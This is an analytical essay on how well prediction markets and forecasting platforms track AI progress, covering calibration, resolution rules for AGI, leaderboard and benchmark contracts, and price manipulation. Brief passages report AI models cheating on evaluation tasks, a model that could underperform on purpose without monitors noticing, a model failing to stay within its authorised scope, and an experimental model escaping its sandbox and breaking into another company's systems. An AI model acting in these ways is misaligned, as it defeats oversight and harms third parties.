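The bias is well supported, but impatience may not explain all of it. To turn a true probability of 17.1% into a forecast of 25%, w would have to be about 1.6, and it seems odd that people would be that impatient for reputation points. Forecasters may also overestimate how often things change. Either way, AI timelines on Metaculus are deadline questions, so this evidence suggests their dates may be too early. But AI made up only 3% of the deadline forecasts, and people forecasting AI have often predicted dates that were too late.

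### The record on AI questions

The largest set of resolved AI markets comes from Manifold, where traders use play money. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* calculated the Brier skill score at three points in each market's life.

| Topic | Markets | 3 days after opening | Halfway | 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 6,146 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
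| AI | 4,215 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| AI safety | 464 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.66 |

AI markets were somewhat less accurate than political markets when they opened and about as accurate near the end. Across all subjects, in markets that took about a year to resolve, prices a few days after opening were barely more accurate than the base rate.

The exact figures deserve little weight because the analysis dropped markets that resolved within a week or attracted fewer than three traders, and nobody could have known which markets those would be when they opened. After a reader pointed this out, the author agreed and decided to take the post down. I wouldn't be surprised if the broad pattern survived a better analysis.

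The samples from Metaculus are much smaller. The company's own 2023 review, *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, covered 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and 88 with numerical answers. The community's Brier score on the yes-or-no questions was 0.207, slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Around that time, only 13 resolved AI questions had a forecast from a year before resolution, and only one had a forecast from three years before. On those 13, the community forecast scored 0.254 and Metaculus's own weighted version scored 0.107, but the sample is too small to tell which figure is typical.

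Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked for bias in forecasts commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so there was no bias overall.

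Prieto found no sign that forecasts made about two years ahead were worse than those made less than a year ahead. This is mildly encouraging, but 69 questions are a weak test. The forecasts were only modestly informative, scoring on average 0.7 bits better than a forecast that treats every answer in the range as equally likely, compared with 2.17 bits for all numerical questions on Metaculus. Peter Mühlbacher, who works for Metaculus, called the comparison a bit unfair because many of the AI questions closed over a year before the answer was known.

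### Benchmarks and AGI dates

Expert panels have also underestimated benchmark progress. In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on existential risk, and by mid-2025, 38 of its near-term questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that subject experts and superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier tournaments, were about equally accurate overall. But according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, both groups expected too little progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters were further off, so their good records on ordinary questions evidently didn't carry over to AI.

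Forecasters seem to have kept underestimating AI progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, concluded in 2026 that the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress. The panelists disagree widely, so some of them may turn out to be right.

One of the panel's newer forecasts will be easy to check. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports predictions of the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI system can complete 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours at the time of the survey in spring 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Both groups seem to expect little or no acceleration, because the long-run trend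 that Sarma and colleagues cite for a similar measure, a doubling every seven months, would give roughly 3.3 hours. Doubling every four months would give about 6 hours.

Forecasters don't all make the same mistake. In December 2024, a forecaster writing in Planned Obsolescence predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. The predictions were somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue.

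All of this evidence comes from panels, individuals and Metaculus. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of real-money AI contracts, so we don't know whether traders underestimate benchmark progress too.

Forecasts of AGI itself are harder to judge because nobody can score them until the question resolves. Sarma and colleagues report that the median Metaculus forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. This shift suggests that the earlier forecasters gave too little weight to rapid progress.

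In August 2025 the median was July 2032, and by early 2026 it had moved several months later. This recent movement is more puzzling, because AI systems kept improving. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions, had risen from roughly 8% for early models to 37%. The move may not have lasted, since another reading from 2026, of uncertain date, was November 2030.

Most of the delay could simply reflect the passage of time. In August 2025, the median was just under seven years away. If forecasters think AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, the median stays that far away for as long as AGI doesn't arrive. By February 2026, the median would then be about the start of 2033, which is what Metaculus showed.

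If AI was improving faster than forecasters expected, they should have raised the yearly chance. They may have made a mistake, or they may have already expected the improvement. Another possible explanation is the resolution rule, which requires a system to pass several different tests. The date depends on whichever test takes longest, so rapid progress on exam questions needn't bring it forward. Separate forecasts for each test would show which explanation is right.

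### The cost of tied-up money

Prices in real-money markets can also stay wrong at long horizons, because even a trader who knows the true probability may have no reason to correct them.

Suppose a contract has four years to run, the true chance of the event is 5%, and a safe investment pays 4% a year. A No contract has a 95% chance of paying $1 in four years, so today it is worth 0.95 / 1.04⁴, or about 81 cents. If Yes trades at 19 cents, a trader can buy No for 81 cents and expect to earn about 4% a year, the same as the safe investment but with much more risk. So Yes can stay near 19 cents, almost four times the event's true probability, because traders have no financial reason to correct the price.

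A trader wouldn't pay more than 5 cents for Yes, so the price could be anywhere between about 5 and 19 cents. The table shows the top of this range for other cases.

| True chance | 1 year to run | 4 years to run | 10 years to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9¢ | 19¢ | 36¢ |
| 25% | 28¢ | 36¢ | 49¢ |
| 50% | 52¢ | 57¢ | 66¢ |

By the same calculation, the price of a likely event can fall too low. If the true chance is 95%, Yes can drop to 81 cents before buying it has a higher expected return than the safe investment.

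A platform can largely fix this by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi began doing so in late 2024, at about 4% a year, though the rate varies. Polymarket introduced a similar 4% reward in 2025, but only for selected long-dated markets. If the platform pays the full safe return, No is worth 95 cents again and Yes can't stay far above 5 cents. If it pays 3% when the safe return is 4%, Yes can stay at about 9 cents. Even with 4% interest, traders who could earn 7% elsewhere wouldn't correct a price of 15 cents.

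Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 was priced at 44 cents in April 2026, with about 3.7 years to run. If traders could earn a safe 4% a year elsewhere and Kalshi paid no interest on their money, that price would be consistent with a true chance as low as 35%. With 3% interest, the lowest consistent figure is about 42%. Tied-up money is therefore probably a fairly small source of error for this contract.

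Tied-up money also can't explain much of the bias in shorter markets. Over two months, a 4% annual return comes to less than 1%, far too little to raise the price of a 14% chance to 20 cents. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that buyers of cheap contracts didn't lose less in events where sellers could put up less cash. Their losses should have been smaller in those events if tied-up money were the main cause.

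### Prices and average beliefs

Economists also disagree about what a price means when traders disagree. Charles Manski showed in 2006 that it can be far from traders' average belief. In his model, each trader has the same amount of money and bets all of it on whichever side looks underpriced. If a Yes contract costs 30 cents and a No contract costs 70 cents, traders buy equal numbers of each only when 30% of the money is on Yes. The price therefore shows that 30% of traders think the chance is above 30%, but it reveals very little else about their beliefs.

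Suppose the market price is 30%, and 30% of traders put the chance just above that while everyone else puts it at zero. The average belief is then about 9%. If instead those 30% are certain the event will happen and everyone else puts the chance just below 30%, the average is about 51%. In general, a price p is consistent with any average belief between p² and 2p − p².

Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that real traders are more careful and bet more the further off they think a price is. If traders follow the Kelly rule, for example, the price equals the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. Under other reasonable assumptions about risk, they found that the price is usually close to the average, though the gap can be larger when beliefs vary widely or the price is near 0 or 1.

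Their reply works well for most markets but is less reassuring for AI, where opinions vary widely. In a 2025 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040 at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%. A Lowy Institute commentary adds that a price doesn't come with a statement of confidence, which American intelligence analysts must give with their probabilities. A price of 50 cents could come from traders with excellent evidence on both sides or from traders who are guessing.

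Where enough contracts have resolved, we can ignore this dispute and check how often events priced at a given level happen. But *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) points out that a market can do well on average and still be badly calibrated at some prices. We can't make this check for AGI, so the theory matters more there.

### Contracts on catastrophe

A contract on human extinction can't give an accurate probability, however long it runs. If the event happens, nobody is left to pay or spend the winnings. Anyone who buys Yes will therefore lose money, and the price should be close to zero even if traders think extinction is likely. The problem is milder for smaller disasters, but traders may still doubt that the exchange would survive to pay them.

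In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would end the world before the start of 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by then. Yudkowsky received his money up front because he couldn't use a payout after the world ended.

This bet is in effect a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. If both men could otherwise borrow or lend at 2% above inflation, $100 would grow to about $129 over the 13 years. Yudkowsky would expect to repay less than that if the chance of disaster is above 35%, so he gains on average above that level and Caplan gains below it.

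An exchange would struggle to offer such bets to strangers because it would need some assurance that the pessimist will repay. The obvious assurance is a deposit, but a pessimist who has to deposit $200 to receive $100 has nothing extra to spend before the disaster. Loans between people who trust each other avoid this problem, but they don't produce a public market price.

### AI systems as traders

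AI forecasting systems could make small markets more accurate by doing research cheaply. Few professionals would spend a week studying a contract that could earn them only a few hundred dollars, but an AI system might do the same research for a few dollars.

AI traders have improved quickly. Asterisk's reviewer says that in January 2024, FutureSearch's AI traders beat most of the human traders in a play-money market, using models that now look primitive. FutureSearch gained 6% on Kalshi, a real-money market, over the summer of 2026. That was well above the risk-free rate, which suggests that its system was finding mispriced contracts, though a few months of profit could be luck.

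*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that, as of May, Metaculus's professional forecasters still beat individual AI systems on questions whose answers nobody yet knew. Most claims that AI had caught up relied on questions that had already resolved, so the systems may have seen the answers in training data or search results. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute projected that AI would match the best humans in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

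Even if AI systems have caught up with human forecasters, their record is mostly on short-term questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far on ForecastBench lean towards the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but this skew is to be expected because long-term questions take longer to resolve.

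AI traders would probably make prices more accurate for AI contracts that settle within months before they did so for those that settle in 2030, because their owners want the same return on tied-up money as anyone else. They may also make similar mistakes, because many of them run on the same few models. If those models underestimate AI progress, a market full of AI traders could converge on the wrong price and stay there.

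### A record that would settle the question

A useful test would take yes-or-no contracts on many AI milestones and record their prices one, three and five years before their deadlines. The platform should pay interest on positions, and researchers should wait until every deadline has passed, because stopping sooner would overrepresent events that happen early. They should then compare the prices with the base rate, a simple extrapolation of past trends, and Metaculus forecasts on the same questions.

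Researchers would need about 84 independent contracts to detect a ten-point error in prices near 30 cents, and about a thousand to test five price levels at all three horizons. The real number is higher because AI contracts aren't independent. One unexpected breakthrough could resolve dozens of them at once. By March 2026, Polymarket's technology category contained only 1,016 separate events, many of them unrelated to AI.

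A programme started at the end of 2026 would have its first one-year results at the end of 2027 and its five-year results at the end of 2031, more than a year after the earliest Metaculus median for AGI.

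## Do the contracts measure AI capability?

A price forecasts only the event in the contract's resolution rule, however accurate it is. Kalshi's contract on OpenAI, as Solflare reproduces it, depends on the company announcing AGI. It would resolve to No if OpenAI built AGI without announcing it, and to Yes if OpenAI announced AGI but most researchers found the system unimpressive.

### Leaderboard contracts

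The contract on which company will have the best AI at the end of 2026 depends on votes by visitors to LM Arena, who compare two anonymous answers. Only votes cast before the site reveals the models' names count towards the official ranking, as Lance! explains.

Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the Elo system in chess. If two models have ratings A and B, the chance that a voter prefers the first is

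1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Arena chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes. Voters prefer a model with a 20-point lead over its rival about 53% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead about 64% of the time. So the "best AI" may lose almost half its contests with the runner-up.

The rules differ in detail between exchanges. Kalshi's rule, as given in Solflare's *Best AI at the end of 2026?*, first compares models by "Rank (UB)", which is one plus the number of models that are better by a statistically clear margin. Several models can share first place, so the rule breaks ties by score, then by number of votes, then by earlier release. Polymarket's rule, which Struct reproduces, also uses rank and then score, but it breaks any remaining tie by the alphabetical order of the companies' names.

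Both rules turn off "style control", Arena's adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. A separate Polymarket contract on the second-best model, in Accrue's *Will Company G have the #2 AI model*, left it on. So a model that wins votes with long, neatly formatted answers could do well under one contract and badly under another on the same votes.

The price of a contract on the top company also reflects rank, not the speed of progress. Suppose Claude leads by 30 points and its contract trades at 66 cents. The price might not move if every company doubled its pace, because the race might stay as close as before. If every company stopped releasing models, Claude's lead would be almost certain to last, and the price would rise towards $1, which an official could misread as a sign of rapid progress.

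Contracts on the scores themselves are better suited to measuring speed. Kalshi's *AISPIKE* terms cover the ratings of models on the leaderboard, which Kalshi checks every morning. Polymarket has a series of contracts on whether any model will reach a given score. But traders have shown little interest. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* listed $95,000 of total volume across five contracts, with $38 traded in the previous day.

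Companies can also inflate their scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Arena let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period it covered. Every score includes some luck, so the best of several scores is usually too high. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. The researchers then entered several versions of their own on the real site and found that choosing the best score gave an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly so.

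A hundred points separate Polymarket's 1550 and 1650 contracts, which traded at 54 and 12 cents in April. Luck alone probably wouldn't add that much. If the scores of ten identical models vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best will be about 15 points too high on average. A 100-point gain would need a standard deviation of about 65, which suggests that the versions really differ. Choosing the best of them rewards companies for tuning their models to Arena's voters, though it isn't cheating. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

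Arena replied that every company may submit models for testing, and that it isn't unfair if some choose to submit more than others. This is a reasonable answer for contracts on rank, because companies that each test ten versions get roughly the same boost. It doesn't help contracts on scores, because the boost would make all the scores too high. A later correction wouldn't help traders either, since Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* terms ignore any revision to the leaderboard after the contract expires.

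### Announcement contracts

The contracts on AGI announcements differ in who must make the announcement and how explicit it must be. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) reproduces Polymarket's rule, and Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* reproduces a broader rule from Kalshi.

| Contract | Who must announce it | What they must announce | Evidence |
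|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI | That it has "attained AGI" | OpenAI |
| Polymarket, OpenAI | OpenAI "or an official representative" | That it has "created" AGI | OpenAI, plus "a consensus of credible reporting" |
| Kalshi, any company | Any company, "officially" | That it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI, in explicit terms ("AGI-level" and "near-AGI" don't count) | The company, its regulatory filings or listed news organisations |

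Remarks by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, tested these rules in September 2026. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, he predicted that people looking back would date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI had reached AGI, he said that in his personal view it had, according to ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*. OpenAI's launch materials made no such formal claim, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted.

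Brockman plausibly counts as an "official representative" under Polymarket's rule, but his personal opinion may not count as an announcement. Kalshi's broader rule looks harder to satisfy, because the company must make the claim officially. Four days after the launch, Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Says AGI Has Arrived* (2026) still covered bets on what OpenAI would announce before 2027, so traders evidently considered the question open.

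After a remark like this, the contract can pay out in two ways. Suppose traders think there is a 20% chance that the remark counts and, if it doesn't, a 10% chance of a clear announcement before the deadline. The contract should then trade at 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10, or 28 cents. About 70% of that price depends on how someone interprets Brockman's words, and the rest depends on what OpenAI says next.

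Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, went further and declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Huang doesn't represent OpenAI, so his opinion shouldn't settle a contract on what OpenAI announces. It was his second such declaration of the year, though in August he had called the milestone senseless. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted that he praised Astra partly by mentioning the 100,000 Nvidia chips OpenAI had used to train it.

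Huang's first declaration, in March, is harder to judge under the contract on any company. "I think we've achieved AGI," he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had defined AGI as a system that could start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Huang pointed out Fridman hadn't required the company to last. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. By "we" he presumably meant the industry, but a trader holding Yes could argue that the head of a public company had used almost exactly the required words. Kalshi's contract was still trading in June, so either it opened after the interview or the remark didn't count.

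A company may also have financial reasons to announce AGI or to avoid announcing it. Jacobs notes that clauses in agreements between companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft depend on whether AGI has arrived. A trader predicting an announcement may learn more from those clauses than from any benchmark.

The prices look odd as forecasts of capability. In June, Kalshi traders gave a 71% chance that some company would announce AGI before 2030. For OpenAI alone, the price had been 44% in April. Both contracts depend on the same technology, so most of the 27-point gap probably reflects how likely other companies are to make the claim when OpenAI doesn't. Traders put the chance of an announcement by any company at 64% before 2029 and 73% before 2031. At these prices, if no company has announced AGI by the start of the year, the chance of an announcement is 19% in 2029 but only 7% in 2030. Traders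 may think that any company willing to make the claim will have done so before 2030, or the later contract may attract too little trading for its price to be reliable. Neither explanation implies that AI research will slow down in 2030.

### Benchmark contracts

A benchmark contract at least depends on what a system does, but the score can vary with the software used to run the test. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system in an unfamiliar game without instructions and measures how well it works out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the test, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with a "provider adapter". Business Standard explains that the adapter let Astra keep its internal reasoning from one move to the next, while the standard software removed it after each move.

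Suppose a contract pays $1 if any model scores at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026, "according to ARC Prize". It resolves Yes if the score with the adapter counts, and No otherwise. Naming ARC Prize as the source doesn't settle which score to use, because both come from ARC Prize.

The 62.7% is more useful to an official who wants to know how fast AI is improving, because that requires testing every model under the same conditions. An official worried about what Astra could do in practice should care more about the 99.9%, because a user would probably let the model keep its notes. Neither score proves that Astra is AGI, as ARC Prize stressed, because the games are much simpler and more predictable than the real world.

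Cheating by models causes a similar problem. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR calculated three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated.

The way cheating is scored can decide whether a contract pays. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that each take a person ten hours. It completes 45 honestly, cheats on 15 and fails the other 40. A contract that requires a success rate of at least 50% would pay if cheating counted as success (60%), but not if it counted as failure (45%).

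| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Winning side |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 45% | No |
| Left out of the total | 53% | Yes |
| Counts as success | 60% | Yes |

The first treatment is probably best for a contract on useful work, since an employer doesn't want a faked result. But a model that gets around a test's rules may be more capable than its honest successes suggest. A model could also do badly on purpose. According to ynet, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra could in some cases do this without the monitoring systems detecting it.

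Contracts on the leading company can also fail by leaving out the company that wins. Kalshi has nine contracts on which company will lead the coding table of LiveBench, a benchmark whose organisers regularly rewrite the questions so that models can't memorise the answers. If a company without a contract comes first, all nine pay nothing, as 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) explains. In August, Abacus.AI, a small company without a contract, was fifth with a modified version of a Chinese open model. A panel of eight experts put the chance of a winner without a contract at 9.5%, so the nine prices should have added up to about 90%.

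The panel also gave Anthropic a 35% chance of finishing first, while traders were bidding almost 60 cents. Anthropic led OpenAI by two points at the time, and seven of the eight experts thought a new coding model from OpenAI was most likely to change the outcome. The panel and the traders disagreed mostly about the companies' release plans.

### Metaculus's lists of tests

In its two main AGI questions, Metaculus tries to avoid relying on a single score or a company's word by requiring one system to pass several tests.

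| Area | First "weakly general" AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a text-only contest | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | At least 90% on a hard set of Winograd problems, such as working out what a pronoun refers to | An average of 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
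| Mathematics or programming | A score in the top quarter on the SAT maths section, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | At least 90% of interview-level programming problems right at the first attempt |
| Action | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed model Ferrari with suitable robotic equipment, from instructions written for people |

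The requirement to assemble a model Ferrari is probably the main thing keeping the second question from resolving. Language models already do very well on exams and programming problems, but assembling the car requires dexterity and physical planning. An AI system that automated most office work and much of AI research would still not meet the question's criteria if it couldn't assemble the car. The Metaculus median of November 2030 may therefore be largely a forecast about robots, which would make it a poor guide for a funder whose main concern is automated research.

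The obstacle to resolving the weaker question is less clear. The Loebner contest no longer runs, so somebody has to judge what would have won it. Few developers have a reason to train a general-purpose model on a 1984 video game. Read literally, the SAT condition excludes any model trained on ten or more old exams, however good it is at mathematics. That probably rules out every model trained on a large part of the internet.

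Requiring every condition to be met also makes the forecast date later. Suppose each of four conditions has an 80% chance of being met by 2030, independently of the others. There is then an 82% chance that at least three are met, but only a 41% chance that all four are. The gap would be smaller in practice because progress on one test usually comes with progress on others. But a demanding list of conditions can still produce a late date even if most of the capabilities arrive early.

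### Capability before release

Product-release contracts are popular with traders, but they depend on a company's decision to release a model to the public. A company can have a capability internally for months before releasing it, or may never release it.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026, then dropped the plan in September over safety concerns. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

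A hypothetical contract pays $1 if OpenAI releases this model by 31 October. Its price should be the chance that the model is ready in time, multiplied by the chance that OpenAI releases it if it is ready. Before the news, traders might put both at 90%, for a price of 81 cents. Afterwards, they know that the model exists but might see only a 3% chance of release, for a price of 3 cents. The price falls even though traders have become more confident that the capability exists. An official using the price to measure AI progress would conclude that it had slowed down.

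Capability and release can systematically move in opposite directions, because the most capable models may give companies and governments the most reason to delay. The contract on Mythos, for example, traded at 17 cents in August. According to Lance!, Anthropic had already built the model and given it to selected organisations, but held it back mainly because of what it could do in cybersecurity and biology. Governments can also restrict a model after its release. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend foreigners' access to it. Anthropic took the model offline and brought it back on 1 July.

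Anthropic added new safety filters to the model before its return, which made it somewhat worse at handling harmless requests. 商傳媒 reports that some experts think the model's leading LiveBench score already reflects the filters. If so, even a benchmark score may understate what the model can do inside the company.

The delay matters for policy because an unreleased model can cause harm. ynet reported that during Astra's development, an experimental OpenAI model escaped its restricted environment, gained internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said this model wasn't Astra. A contract on that model's public release would not have paid out when the break-in happened, so regulators relying on such contracts would have had no warning.

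### Disputed outcomes

Even a rule that seems sensible can fail when its sources disagree. In 2024, traders put more than $6 million into contracts on Venezuela's presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. According to a16z crypto's *What to do when prediction markets fail*, the outcome could follow "official information", which favoured Maduro, or a "consensus of credible reporting", which favoured the opposition. Polymarket eventually paid out on the opposition candidate, and traders who lost complained that they had been robbed.

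Polymarket's contract on OpenAI and AGI relies on the same two kinds of source. These could conflict if OpenAI denied having announced AGI while most newspapers reported that it had, or if the company claimed AGI while most reporters doubted it. ClearMarket, which grades contracts for clarity, gave this one a C, partly because the rule includes no method for resolving such conflicts.

If someone challenges the outcome, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on it. UMA holders decided a market with over $200 million in bets on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit. The BBC and other outlets described his clothes at a NATO summit as a suit, and the market initially resolved to Yes, but it flipped to No after a dispute. a16z crypto, which invests in this industry, warns that when traders expect such rulings, prices start to reflect the likely ruling as well as the likelihood of the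 event.

Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Markets Face a Growing Problem With Language Rules* (2026) describes disputes over wording as a growing problem, and they aren't limited to crypto exchanges. One on Kalshi concerned whether Cardi B "performed" at the 2026 Super Bowl. She danced on stage at half-time, but viewers couldn't tell whether she was singing. Kalshi had taken more than $47.3 million in bets on who would perform, and settled the market under a rule for ambiguous cases, according to Fortune (2026). A claim to have built AGI is likely to produce much more doubt than this televised performance did.

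### A contract fit for policy

A government or funder should start with the event that would change its decision and write the rule around that. For a funder worried about AI systems that do AI research, a better contract might have this rule:

> This contract pays $1 if, by 31 December 2028, one AI system passes at least three of five named tests of month-long research and software tasks. A named evaluator writes the tasks and keeps them secret. Systems count whether or not the public can use them. Developers may choose the software around the model, within a fixed cost per task. Cheating counts as failure. A named panel decides disputes within 30 days, and its members must have no money in the market.

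Using several tests protects the contract from a fluke on one of them. Astra broke records on ARC-AGI-3, but Live Science reports that it scored no higher than its predecessor on an index of general reasoning from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Two contracts, each based on one of these measures, would have given very different pictures of the same model. Requiring three passes out of five also means that one obscure test can't delay the result for years, as the model Ferrari test might.

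Secret tasks prevent developers from training on the answers, but the rule also needs to limit attempts. Suppose a test has 200 tasks and a pass mark of 50%. A model with a true success rate of 47% has roughly a one-in-five chance of passing by luck. If a company submits ten equally good versions and each gets a fresh set of tasks, the chance that at least one passes is about 90%. The rule should allow each company only one or two official attempts a year, or set the pass mark high enough to allow for luck.

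The panel would also need protection from conflicts of interest. In the market for insurance against bond defaults, committees of major traders vote on whether a default has occurred, and critics have accused them of secrecy and inconsistent decisions. a16z crypto hopes that language models could help judge outcomes more neutrally, but a model used to judge AI contracts might be made by one of the companies being judged.

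The condition on unreleased systems is the hardest to meet, because a contract can't force a company to let an evaluator test them. Without that access, the contract should cover only released systems, and officials should treat its price as a forecast of release and allow for capabilities that arrive earlier. They can easily find many of the other problems by having the evaluator apply the draft rule to a few existing models before trading opens. A trial with Astra, for instance, would have shown that a rule based on ARC-AGI-3 has to specify the test software.

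## How cheaply can an AI price be moved, and by whom?

A contract gives a poor forecast if one trader can set its price, even if its resolution rule is excellent. A few thousand dollars would probably be enough to move the price of Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI, although the millions of dollars traded on some AI contracts make their prices look expensive to move.

### Depth and volume

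Kalshi and Polymarket both run on order books. An order book lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. Suppose the highest bid for Yes on some AI milestone is 13 cents, and traders are offering to sell Yes at these prices:

| Price of Yes | Contracts for sale | Cost of buying them all | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15¢ | 500 | $75 | $75 |
| 17¢ | 1,000 | $170 | $245 |
| 20¢ | 2,000 | $400 | $645 |
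| 25¢ | 3,000 | $750 | $1,395 |

A trader who spends $645 buys all 3,500 contracts on sale below 25 cents, which raises the midpoint from 14 cents to 19 cents. If the trader then bids 24 cents for another 100 contracts, the midpoint rises to 24.5 cents, and the bid costs at most $24. If the true chance is 14%, the 3,500 contracts are worth $490 on average, so the trader has raised the displayed price by more than ten points for an expected loss of about $155.

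A market's depth is the number of contracts waiting at each price. Total volume is a poor guide to depth, because past traders may have left. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) measured depth in 600 Polymarket markets in early 2026. In the typical market, the best price held only 14% of the depth at the ten best prices, so a large order had to trade at several prices. Markets with ten times the volume had only about 2.6 times the depth, after adjusting for duration, price and subject. Most of these markets were about cryptocurrency or sport, and AI wasn't a separate category.

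Published volume figures can also be too high. Paradigm's *Polymarket Volume Is Being Double-Counted* (2025) found that most dashboards counted every Polymarket trade twice, because the exchange's blockchain records one event for each side of the trade. Paradigm has invested in Kalshi, as Protos' *Polymarket volume misreported as data providers double-count trades, report* points out, but anyone can check the public trading records. Some traders inflate volume by trading with themselves. Dubach estimated that such trades made up about 1% of trades in the typical market and 22% in the worst, using a method that catches only the simplest cases.

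Polymarket's AGI contract had roughly $9,100 of liquidity but only $10 of trading in the 24 hours to 11 May 2026, according to Orrery. Individual trades that month ranged from under $2 to about $50. One account on Struct's list bought about 15 Yes contracts for $1.88 and sold the same number for $1.61 within roughly an hour, a loss of 14%. If the $9,100 covers standing orders to both buy and sell, a buyer could take every Yes contract on offer for less than that.

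Important questions don't necessarily attract deep markets. Kalshi's COVID contracts, which averaged $8,000 in trades, are a discouraging precedent for AI markets. One was on whether Germany would have more than 35,000 cases in a particular week of December 2021. Asterisk reports that it traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and then paid out. A deeper market might also have priced the contract too low, but a health ministry using these contracts would have relied on prices that a single trader could set.

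Exchanges pay people to supply liquidity. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (2026) cites Kalshi's incentive programme and a separate one for professional market makers. Neither appears to target AI contracts, and no government or foundation appears to subsidise trading in them.

### The cost of moving a subsidised price

A sponsor could create depth with Hanson's automated market maker, which always offers to trade. Polymarket began with an automated market maker and later switched to an order book. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) attributes the switch to the arrival of enough traders to quote their own prices. AI contracts with few traders may still need an automated market maker, whose formula lets us calculate exactly what manipulation would cost.

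The sponsor chooses a number b, which sets the liquidity. Once traders hold y Yes contracts and n No contracts, the market maker's cost function is

C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

and the price of Yes is

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Each trader pays the increase in C that their purchase causes. It follows from the two formulas that C = n − b × ln(1 − p). Buying Yes leaves n unchanged, so raising the price from p to p′ costs

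b × ln[(1 − p) / (1 − p′)]

Raising the price from 20% to 40% costs b × ln(0.8/0.6), or about 0.29b. With b at $10,000, the manipulator pays $2,877 for 9,808 contracts. If 20% was the right probability, those contracts are worth $1,962 on average, so the expected loss is $915.

| b | Paid to move the price from 20% to 40% | Expected loss if 20% was right | Most the sponsor can lose, opening at 50% |
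|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $288 | $92 | $693 |
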